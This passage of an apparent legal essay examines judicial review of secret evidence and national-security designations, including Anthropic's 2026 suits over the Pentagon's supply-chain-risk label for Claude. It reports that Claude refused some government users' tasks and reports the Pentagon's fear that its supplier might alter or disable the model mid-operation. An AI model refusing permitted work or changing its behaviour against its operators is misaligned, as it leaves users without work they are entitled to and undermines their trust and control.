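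In late August 2026 the case was returning to Judge Friedman, with DJI still on the list. In June the Pentagon had published a new list with additional reasons for including DJI, among them an alleged affiliation with the People's Armed Police, a Chinese paramilitary force. The appeal court left open whether the new list could make the dispute over the old one moot, so Judge Friedman may never have to rule on the secret passage.

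### The judge reads alone

Congress and the agencies generally provide for ex parte, in camera review when they expect secret evidence to reach a court. In 2024, Congress amended the law on Chinese military companies with a clause that allows such review. The Code of Federal Regulations has a nearly identical clause for decisions under the Commerce Department's rules on foreign technology in American supply chains.

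A careful judge working alone can find many flaws in the government's case. A secret passage may address the wrong legal test or cite a document that doesn't support it, and a public summary may express more certainty than the intelligence report behind it. The judge can also ask the government's lawyers hard questions, but usually can't recognise that a plausible statement about a stranger is false.

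Rahinah Ibrahim's case shows how hard it can be to test secret evidence. In January 2005, police arrested Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, at San Francisco airport because her name was on the government's no-fly list. She sued, and the government fought for years to keep its reasons secret. In 2014 Judge William Alsup found that an FBI agent had misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes. The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when he had to answer questions under oath for the lawsuit. A judge who read only the form would have seen what looked like a correctly completed form, signed by an experienced agent.

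The usual defense of private review is that it is better than none. The history of the state secrets privilege gives this defense some support. The privilege lets the executive keep evidence out of a lawsuit altogether if disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the responsible department must claim it formally, and the judge decides whether the danger is real, if possible without reading the evidence. If the claim succeeds, neither side can use the evidence. The judge then either lets the case continue without it or dismisses the case because it can't be tried fairly or safely.

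The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows sued over the crash of a bomber that was testing secret equipment, and the Air Force refused to produce its accident report. The justices upheld the refusal without reading the report. When one victim's daughter obtained a copy about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little, if anything, about the secret equipment. A federal appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that details of how the bomber worked might once have been sensitive. But a judge who had read the report could have considered releasing the pages on maintenance.

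The privilege can also hurt companies. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors blamed delays to a stealth aircraft on the Navy's failure to share what it knew. The Supreme Court held that no court could try that question without exposing secrets, and left both sides roughly where they stood before the lawsuit. The privilege is less useful to a hybrid body defending an order, because it keeps secret evidence out of the case. Private submission suits such a body better because it lets the judge rely on that evidence.

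### How much can a summary say?

As with the letters in *Suirui*, an unclassified summary is useful to a company only if it is specific enough to check. American law guarantees rather little here. Four days after the DJI ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) extended the rule from *Ralls* to the Pentagon's list. In October 2024 the Pentagon withdrew its first listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and immediately relisted it on partly new grounds, without first showing it the new unclassified evidence. The court held that Hesai should have seen that evidence and been able to reply before the decision became final. The government said that a warning would help companies hide their ownership, but could not explain how that applied to a publicly traded company already on the list. It also argued that Hesai had not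 shown what it would have said in reply, but the judges said they couldn't assume a reply would have made no difference.

Hesai stays on the list while the Pentagon corrects its procedure. DJI had lost a similar claim because its lawyers argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its trade, which was hard to believe because DJI was the market leader. Hesai's lawyers succeeded by pointing to the government contracts and grants that a listed company is automatically barred from getting.

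Neither ruling entitles a company to a summary of classified evidence. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, came closer in 2012 in a case about an Islamic charity in Oregon whose assets the Treasury had frozen. It held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence, and had violated due process by offering neither. The charity still lost on that point because the court thought this information would not have changed the result.

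Since 2024, Congress has required a published justification for each company named in the unclassified part of the Pentagon's list. DJI's entry in June 2026 was a paragraph that listed affiliations and designations but did not give the evidence for them. DJI can at least deny these claims, which it could not do if they were redacted.

British judges have gone further when a person's liberty is at stake. The leading case, *AF (No 3)* (2009), concerned control orders, which let the government put terrorism suspects under curfew and restrict whom they met, largely on secret evidence. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, followed a European Court of Human Rights ruling from earlier that year and held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations (what British lawyers call the "gist") to give effective instructions to the lawyer representing him in the secret hearing. If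 the case disclosed to him consists only of general assertions and the decisive evidence is secret, the hearing is unfair, however strong that evidence is.

After the ruling, the government could no longer keep a man under curfew without telling him roughly what he was accused of. The Home Office dropped the orders against AF and another of the men rather than tell them more. Whether that was a good result depends on whether they were dangerous, which the public can't judge. In 2011, however, the Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination had no automatic right to the gist of the secret evidence. A company that has lost an investment is unlikely to get stronger protection than he did.

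### A lawyer who can read the file

A court can also let the company's own lawyer read the secret evidence on condition that the lawyer doesn't tell the company about it. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have worked this way for years. The lawyer knows the client's business and can still ask the client innocent-sounding questions about it after reading the evidence. Officials dislike the arrangement because the client may work out what the government knows from a question about one particular customer.

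The weakness of this method is that the government is a party to the case and also decides who holds a clearance. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who often represents whistleblowers, had held clearances for more than two decades when the Trump administration revoked his. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Appeals Revival of Whistleblower Lawyer's Clearance* (2026) reports that Judge Ali, who also heard the *Suirui* case, ruled in December 2025 that Zaid was entitled to relief in a case about "the government's retribution". The administration appealed. A company's defence is not very secure if its lawyer can lose access for displeasing the government. Even a lawyer who keeps a clearance, such as Nitze, needs permission to read the particular file.

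### Special advocates

Parliament created special advocates in 1997 for deportation cases and extended them to civil cases generally in the Justice and Security Act 2013. ION Analytics notes that the government can ask for the same closed material procedure when a company challenges an order under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the British counterpart of the CFIUS statute.

The government first asks the court to allow closed evidence. If the judge agrees, a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer, can talk freely with the excluded party until the government hands over the secret file. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the party. In the closed hearing, the advocate argues that some of the evidence is safe to disclose and challenges whatever stays secret. If the judge orders disclosure and the government refuses, the judge can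 stop it from relying on the evidence.

LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, went through this procedure after the government forced it to sell a broadband company. In January 2021 it had paid £100 for the company, which was not yet operating and which it renamed Upp. It invested £143.7 million in building a fibre network in the east of England. A senior official had said beforehand that she "could not imagine" the government intervening. But the new Act applied to purchases made before it took effect, and in December 2022 a minister ordered LetterOne to sell because the Russian state might put pressure on its ultimate owners.

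LetterOne accepted that there was a risk but argued that the government could have dealt with it through a package of restrictions that officials called Remedy B. The package included government approval of directors, outside audits, and strict limits on the information and sites the group could access. The High Court's *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024) records how much LetterOne could find out about why officials had rejected Remedy B.

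At a closed hearing in February 2024, Mr Justice Swift asked the government for an open account of the role of the National Cyber Security Centre, its technical authority on the subject. LetterOne then learned that two experts with 40 years' experience between them had concluded that Remedy B would not reduce the risks "in any meaningful way". Its lawyers asked for the underlying documents, but the judge refused because he didn't think a fair decision required them. The closed hearing had led to more disclosure, though mainly of a conclusion that helped the government, and LetterOne still could not find out why the experts thought the audits and access limits would fail.

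At the main hearing, two special advocates argued LetterOne's side in the closed sessions. Its own lawyers argued in open court that if the government could safely release summaries during the lawsuit, it could have released them before the decision, when a reply might have mattered. They relied on *Bank Mellat (No 2)*, in which the Supreme Court ruled for an Iranian bank in 2013 partly on that ground. Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed LetterOne's case in November 2024. She agreed that fairness very often requires officials to disclose the gist, but held that they need not disclose as much before a decision as in a later lawsuit. LetterOne had received the gist of the risks in a letter, met officials twice and sent three sets of comments.

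That seems a generous view of the government's procedure. LetterOne knew why officials were worried about its owners, but the dispute was about Remedy B, and LetterOne learned of the experts' objections only after Virgin Media O2 had bought Upp in September 2023.

LetterOne got permission to appeal only on whether it should have received compensation. The Court of Appeal's *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) notes that Farbey reached her conclusions on the open evidence and found further support for them in the closed evidence, which she discussed in a secret judgment. Neither side asked the appeal judges to read that judgment, and they did not. They dismissed the appeal in November 2025, according to Solicitors Journal's *L1T FM Holdings v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*. Paul, Weiss' *UK Court Rules No Right to Fair Value Compensation* describes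 this as the third judgment on the Act and, like the earlier ones, very deferential to the government.

Special advocates have been among the system's harshest critics. In 2011, when the government proposed using closed procedures in civil cases generally, 57 of them responded that such procedures were inherently unfair. Their main complaint is that they can't ask the client about the evidence once they have read it. They may ask the court for permission, but they seldom do because the government sees the request, which can reveal their tactics. They have also complained that the government discloses material late and that they have no practical way to call their own experts.

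Special advocates sometimes catch what a judge would miss. In 2006, one who happened to be acting in two deportation cases noticed that the government had given incompatible accounts of the same false passport. Each account was believable by itself, so the judge in either case could have read the whole file and found nothing wrong.

### The surveillance court's outside lawyers

The United States has a weaker version of the special advocate in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves wiretaps and other surveillance in national security cases. For decades the court normally heard only from the government. In 2015 Congress required it to keep a panel of at least five outside lawyers and experts eligible for security clearances. The court must appoint one of them as an amicus curiae, or friend of the court, when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it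 finds the appointment inappropriate.

These outsiders can change the outcome of a case. In 2018 they argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans broke the law, partly because the bureau was not keeping the required records of its searches. The court largely agreed. The government appealed and lost, and the FBI changed its rules.

The amicus advises the court and does not represent the person under surveillance, who generally doesn't know the case exists. This arrangement works reasonably well for arguments about what a statute means, which a good lawyer can make without a client. It helps much less with an ordinary wiretap application, where the most likely mistake is factual and the court usually doesn't appoint an amicus.

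Congress could adapt the idea for companies that challenge hybrid bodies. These companies already know about the case, so an outside lawyer could spend weeks with them before opening the secret file, as a British special advocate does. This would also respond fairly directly to Gorsuch's suggestion.

### How often does it change the result?

Nobody seems to have good figures on how often special advocates change the result of a case. British ministers must report each year how often the government asks for closed procedures and how many closed judgments the courts give, but those reports don't cover the advocates' effect. An advocate's best work may also end in a settlement, or in a closed judgment that only a few people can read.

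The Guantánamo cases come closest to measuring how often secret evidence survives a challenge. Lawyers with security clearance could read much of the secret evidence and argue about it before a judge. Mark Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall University's law school found in 2012 that prisoners had won 59 percent of the first 34 cases. After the D.C. Circuit told trial judges in 2010 to look at the government's evidence more favourably, prisoners won only one of the next twelve. The early results suggest that much secret evidence looks weaker once a capable opponent has read it, but the later ones suggest that this doesn't help much if the judge is already inclined to believe the government. Imprisonment is very different from a blocked investment, though, so there is little reason to expect companies to win at the earlier rate.

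Private review by a judge is better than none, but those are seldom the only options. A judge who has read the file can also press the government for a summary or ask for a cleared lawyer to read it. Ibrahim's case is a strong reason to try one of these before deciding whether the evidence is true. Relying on private review alone is also dangerous because when a judge reports that secret evidence supports the government, the public takes this as confirmation, even though nobody on the other side has tested the evidence.

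Judge Friedman may soon face this choice. If the blacked-out passage depends on something DJI could easily check, such as a contract or a customer, he could ask the Pentagon to release a sentence about it. If the Pentagon refuses, he could let Nitze, who already has clearance, read the passage.

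## How far do judges defer once they reach the substance?

A judge who has read all the evidence still has to decide how far to trust the officials' interpretation of it. Deference means giving weight to the executive's judgment instead of deciding the question afresh. Its effect is usually hard to isolate, because a company that loses to a hybrid body may have lost because of deference, secret evidence or a finality clause. The effect is easier to see in two lawsuits that Anthropic brought in 2026, which arose from the same dispute with the Pentagon. Both courts could review the decision largely on public evidence, but Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington.

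### Deference about what?

The modern doctrine draws heavily on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had refused a security clearance to a labourer at a submarine base, and the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons. The justices thought that predicting who might betray a secret takes expertise that outsiders lack, and that Congress had not clearly given the board that task. Government lawyers have since cited *Egan* in disputes that have little to do with clearances.

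The Court deferred again in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by teaching them peaceful ways to settle disputes. It accepted the government's prediction that such help would free the groups' resources for violence. But it also wrote that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

Judges defer most readily to predictions of danger. They are supposed to interpret statutes themselves, particularly since 2024, when the Supreme Court told them to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Motives are harder to review, because an official may use national security as a pretext to hide the real reason for a decision. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite the President's hostile remarks about Muslims, because security concerns could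 explain the policy on their own. A year later, in a case about the census, it rejected a cabinet secretary's official reason for adding a question on citizenship because the evidence didn't fit it. A judge who suspects a pretext in a security case could cite the first decision to uphold the government's action or the second to reject its stated reason.

### The quarrel over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms. Military users could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision. The Pentagon worked under such restrictions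 for about two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new term letting it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

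The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two separate statutes on March 3. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

### Two statutes with similar names for the danger

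One designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts. The other rested on an older law that covers only the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence and commanding troops. Both laws require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to reduce supply chain risk and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

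| | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. 4713 and 1327) | Pentagon statute (10 U.S.C. 3252) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | "Any person" | "An adversary" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it |
| Does the supplier get notice first? | Yes, unless national security is urgent | The statute doesn't require it |
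| Where can the supplier sue? | Only in the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice | In a federal district court |
| What happened to Anthropic? | It lost on September 25 | It won on August 27 |

Under the 2018 Act's urgency exception, the agency may act first but must then give notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable. The Pentagon statute relies more on checks inside the government. The Secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they were inadequate. The department's own rules also require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary.

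### What the Pentagon feared

Most of the Pentagon's case came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He called Claude a black box in the hands of a hostile company. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company believed the armed forces had crossed one of its red lines.

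Michael relied on two conversations in particular. He said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that the officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses press reports in the court record to link this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A commander who heard about either conversation might reasonably wonder whether Claude would work next time.

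The government's supporters didn't think it needed to prove that Anthropic was malicious. A fellow of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, compared with fifteen for Anthropic. The institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier endangers operations simply by being able to withhold or alter critical technology, or to set conditions on its use. It adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, similarly argued in a statement carried by the local radio station WFMD that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems.

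Anthropic objected to being labelled a security threat. It never claimed that the Pentagon had to keep buying Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The company explained that a Claude model doesn't change once the Pentagon has installed it, and that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or turn it off. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they install it. The two prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude that the executive asked about.

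### A stay refused

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while the case continued. It offered evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. It also pointed out that the Pentagon was ordering contractors to drop Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

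On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to block the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk while its case proceeded. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes them weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that a later victory couldn't repair, but thought its interests were mainly financial. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

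The order didn't decide whether the designation was lawful, but it left Anthropic under the designation for the months that decision took. Two weeks earlier, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had weighed the same kinds of harm differently and suspended the other designation, along with the bans that the President and Hegseth had announced. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities* reported officials' complaints that her order intruded on the President's role as Commander in Chief and would disrupt military operations.

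By the hearing on May 19, the three judges in Washington no longer seemed to agree. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried Claude might not work as the government wanted, and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Henderson asked Anthropic's lawyer whether she had missed some evidence that the company was a bad actor. She then called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime, a legal news site.

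### The D.C. Circuit sides with the Pentagon

Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on September 25 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, who wrote the opinion, began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. The argument over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it was told.

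The main legal question was whether this amounted to a supply chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority read the 2018 Act's definition to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function to the user, whether or not they meant any harm. The judges said that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

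Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority thought this was irrelevant because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions for ever. This is the strongest technical argument in the opinion, because a military that stopped updating its software to escape its supplier's influence would soon have obsolete software. Testing a new version would catch many problems, but it couldn't cover every order the model might receive in a war.

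The majority also accepted that no milder measure would have been enough. In its view, a narrower remedy would have required the Pentagon to investigate how each of its main contractors used Claude, and Hegseth was entitled to choose a complete break over that delay and expense.

Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon had claimed urgency to skip advance notice. The judges ruled that any mistake was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to change his mind on June 3. Since its arguments had already failed, Anthropic couldn't show that making them sooner would have helped. Its constitutional due process claim also failed, because the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after the decision.

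This is hard to reconcile with the same court's ruling in *Hesai* less than six weeks earlier, when it would not assume that a reply before the decision would have made no difference. Unlike in *Hesai*, Anthropic had actually replied and Hegseth had rejected what it said. But Hegseth had publicly announced on February 27 that his decision was final, which probably made him less open to persuasion in June than he would have been in January. An agency could also draw the unfortunate lesson that it can act first, listen later and cite its own refusal to change its mind as proof that listening earlier would have been pointless.

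To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government had taken serious action against it, and that the speech had caused the action. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority accepts the first two but finds no causal link. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term.

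Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". The majority thought such language was rarely a sound basis for judging whether an official action is lawful, and noted that the post also dealt with the contract term.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson, who had written the court's opinion in *Ralls*, thought the 2018 Act didn't apply to Anthropic. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she thought Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply chain risk, apparently because its summary omits a "not".) The word "manipulate" can be innocent, as when a physiotherapist manipulates a shoulder, or sinister, as when a fraudster manipulates an account. Henderson took the sinister meaning because the word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. On her reading, the Act covers deliberate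 subversion and deceit, but not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

She also asked what would happen to the company that replaced Anthropic. If Hegseth made a demand it disliked, it would have to agree or risk being labeled a national security threat itself. She did not decide the free speech claim because she would have struck down the designation under the statute.

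One difficulty with the majority's reading is how much it could cover. Anthropic also trains Claude not to help build biological or nuclear weapons. If training a product to refuse something counts as manipulating it, the definition could cover any AI company that trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and perhaps a software firm that limits how many people may use its program. The only restraint left would be the Secretary's own judgment of whether exclusion was necessary. The majority could answer that Congress chose the words "any person" and that a refusal at the wrong moment can get soldiers killed, whatever its reason. But if Congress meant to cover every product with built-in limits, it is odd that it listed mostly hostile acts.

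The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning, and argues that Congress's statements about the Act describe a different kind of threat.

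### The California judgment

Lin's final judgment of August 27 covered the designation under the Pentagon statute, the President's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. By then the government had conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban and that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box AI model.

The judge held that the Pentagon statute covers covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on a contract term. Even with the greatest possible deference, she found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would secretly tamper with its own product.

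The Pentagon had also skipped most of the internal checks. Hegseth declared that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. His six identical letters to congressional committees lacked the required discussion of alternatives. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the intelligence under secretary. Michael said a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but the department had not changed its rules to match.

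On due process, Lin followed *Hesai* and found that the government had both damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The government should therefore have heard the company before acting. Nothing suggested an emergency, and the government could not use secrecy as a justification because it had filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

Her reasoning shows unusually clearly what a right of reply can do. Michael told the court on March 17 that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic explained in the lawsuit that it couldn't. In his next statement, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk in future versions, and the government eventually said that real-time access was not its true concern. Anthropic had corrected the central factual claim in the file within weeks of filing suit, and could presumably have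 done so in February if anyone had asked.

### The evidence of retaliation

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She began with the officials' own writing, in which the President had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth had attacked its arrogance, rhetoric and ideology. Michael's formal memorandum, which is harder to dismiss as bluster, made the same complaint in milder terms. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was dealing with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It is difficult to see how public criticism would make the company's software more dangerous.

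The order of events also looked wrong, because Hegseth announced the result on a Friday and Michael wrote the analysis supporting it the following Monday. The record contained no supply chain concern about Anthropic from earlier years, although the company had worked under similar restrictions throughout.

Officials also behaved as if they didn't believe in the threat. Hegseth had talked of forcing Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence.

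The government's best reply was that it would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the government had said in another filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract. If so, she reasoned, signing would not have spared Anthropic the designation, so its refusal to sign doesn't fully explain why the Pentagon acted.

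She cancelled Hegseth's ban and the designation, and barred agencies from carrying out the President's order. Unlike the court in *Hesai*, she did not leave the designation in place, because she had found mistakes of substance that a better procedure would not fix. But Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the government remained free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

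### Why the courts disagreed

Differences in the wording of the statutes explain much of the split. An honest supplier that restricts its own product might count as "any person" who may "manipulate" it, but is much harder to describe as "an adversary" who may "subvert" a system. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so the two judgments can both be right on that point.

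The judges also disagreed about more than the definition. Both statutes require the Secretary to find, in almost the same words, that no milder measure is reasonably available. Lin looked for evidence that someone had considered the alternatives and found only a bare assertion. Katsas and Rao accepted that a clean break was simpler. A clean break is usually simpler, so the requirement won't restrain the Secretary much if simplicity is enough to satisfy it.

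The two courts also judged different penalties. The D.C. Circuit had to consider only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which resembles a customer's decision to stop buying. Lin also had to consider a ban that reached every federal agency, including ones with no military role, and an order to companies about their private business. The Supreme Court gives the government more freedom over speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public, and Lin held that these measures went well beyond a customer's choice. Their breadth also made the security explanation less believable, because stopping a caterer on a military base from using Claude to write menus doesn't protect a weapons system.

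On free speech, the two judges looked at the same three days in February but attributed the exclusion to different causes. In his statement of February 26, Amodei both refused to sign and publicly criticized the government, so the timing fits either theory. When one act is both speech and a business decision, the side with the burden of proving causation is likely to lose. Katsas required Anthropic to show that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin decided that speech was a substantial motive, and then required the government to show that it would have done the same anyway.

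It also mattered how the judges read the officials' own words. Katsas treated Hegseth's insults as incidental to a contract dispute, while Lin treated them as evidence of motive, especially after she found similar complaints in the memorandum. She also looked beyond the official record and admitted Michael's email because she had already found signs of pretext. The majority was right that Anthropic had spoken freely for years without punishment. But that history doesn't explain why an ordinary disagreement over terms ended with a ban on the company's unrelated business, or why Michael thought he was close to a deal with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat.

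The courts differed most over how far to defer to the Secretary when the risk was uncertain. Neither believed that Anthropic had sabotaged anything, and both accepted that future models are hard to predict. Katsas concluded that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. Lin wanted some reason to think that Anthropic was more dangerous than its competitors, and the only one she found was that officials no longer trusted it. The D.C. Circuit's approach makes sense if a mistake could kill people during a war. Its weakness is that every AI model is unpredictable, so an official could use the same argument against any company they distrust.

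Even so, both courts examined far more than a court can in a challenge to a presidential order under the CFIUS statute. With no finality clause to stop them, they interpreted the definition of the threat, compared it with the evidence, checked whether officials had followed the required steps and decided the constitutional claims. Anthropic could read and answer the evidence, but it still lost in the court that was more willing to accept the Secretary's judgment. A company in DJI's position, which can't read part of the case against it, would be at a greater disadvantage.

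### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, in which the full D.C. Circuit would reconsider its three-judge panel's decision. The court had not announced whether it would do so by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but full courts rarely rehear cases, so the pattern suggests that Anthropic has somewhat better odds than most losing parties.

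In California, the government appealed in April against Lin's preliminary order. The Ninth Circuit paused that appeal at both sides' request to wait for the ruling in Washington. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would also appeal against the final judgment. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's free speech ruling while the D.C. Circuit left its panel's decision in place, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take the dispute. For now, the judgments allow Anthropic to compete for work at civilian agencies, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

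## What can legislators do with what they learn in closed briefings?

Courts review a hybrid body's decision only when somebody sues, and the people who sue are nearly always those who lost, so nobody sues when CFIUS clears a deal it should have blocked. Members of Congress can ask about deals wrongly cleared as well as deals wrongly blocked, and officials often give them the secret part of the answer in a closed briefing, a non-public session for legislators or staff with security clearances. A briefed member generally can't publish what they hear or reverse the decision. They can still vote on money, appointments and laws, but they need the votes of colleagues, most of whom did not attend the briefing.

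### Who gets into the room

Most intelligence reaches Congress through one intelligence committee in each chamber. Committees that oversee a particular department also receive classified information about its work. Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022) says that the committees with jurisdiction over a regulator have the clearest claim to its confidential files, but that committees with broad investigative powers are likely to demand them too.

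Whether members of Congress can see classified material held by a committee they don't sit on depends on that committee's rules. The House intelligence committee can refuse a colleague access to its files, show part of them or offer only a briefing, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also decides whether the colleague may take notes or bring an aide with a security clearance, and it may restrict access at the executive branch's request. The House Armed Services Committee is more open, and its rules are meant to let any representative who asks see its classified material.

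The President can temporarily withhold information about a covert action, a secret operation to influence events abroad, from even the full intelligence committees. By law he must normally tell the committees before the operation starts, but in extraordinary circumstances he may tell only the "Gang of Eight" (both parties' leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee). The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this rule to 1980, after President Carter had tried to rescue the American hostages in Iran without telling the committees first. Since 2010 the President has had to give written reasons for limiting the notice. Within 180 days he must either let the full committees see the material or explain why he still can't. The eight members may object to the operation but cannot veto it.

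By custom, officials brief only the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees on other sensitive intelligence. The Gang of Eight rule covers covert action, so it doesn't apply to CFIUS's reviews of investments. But if the threat analysis in a CFIUS case relies on a source that only the four intelligence committee leaders know about, the banking committees that oversee CFIUS may hear the conclusion without learning what supports it.

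Aides with security clearances are also scarce. Each senator or representative may normally have two on their personal staff, though senators on certain committees get one more and any senator can ask for a waiver. A representative's personal aides can't be cleared for Sensitive Compartmented Information, which includes much of the intelligence from human sources and intercepted messages. Golan Rodgers, a former chief of staff to a House subcommittee, argued in a memo for NPEC, a research group in Washington, that Congress has weakened its own oversight by imposing these limits on itself.

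### What a member may say afterwards

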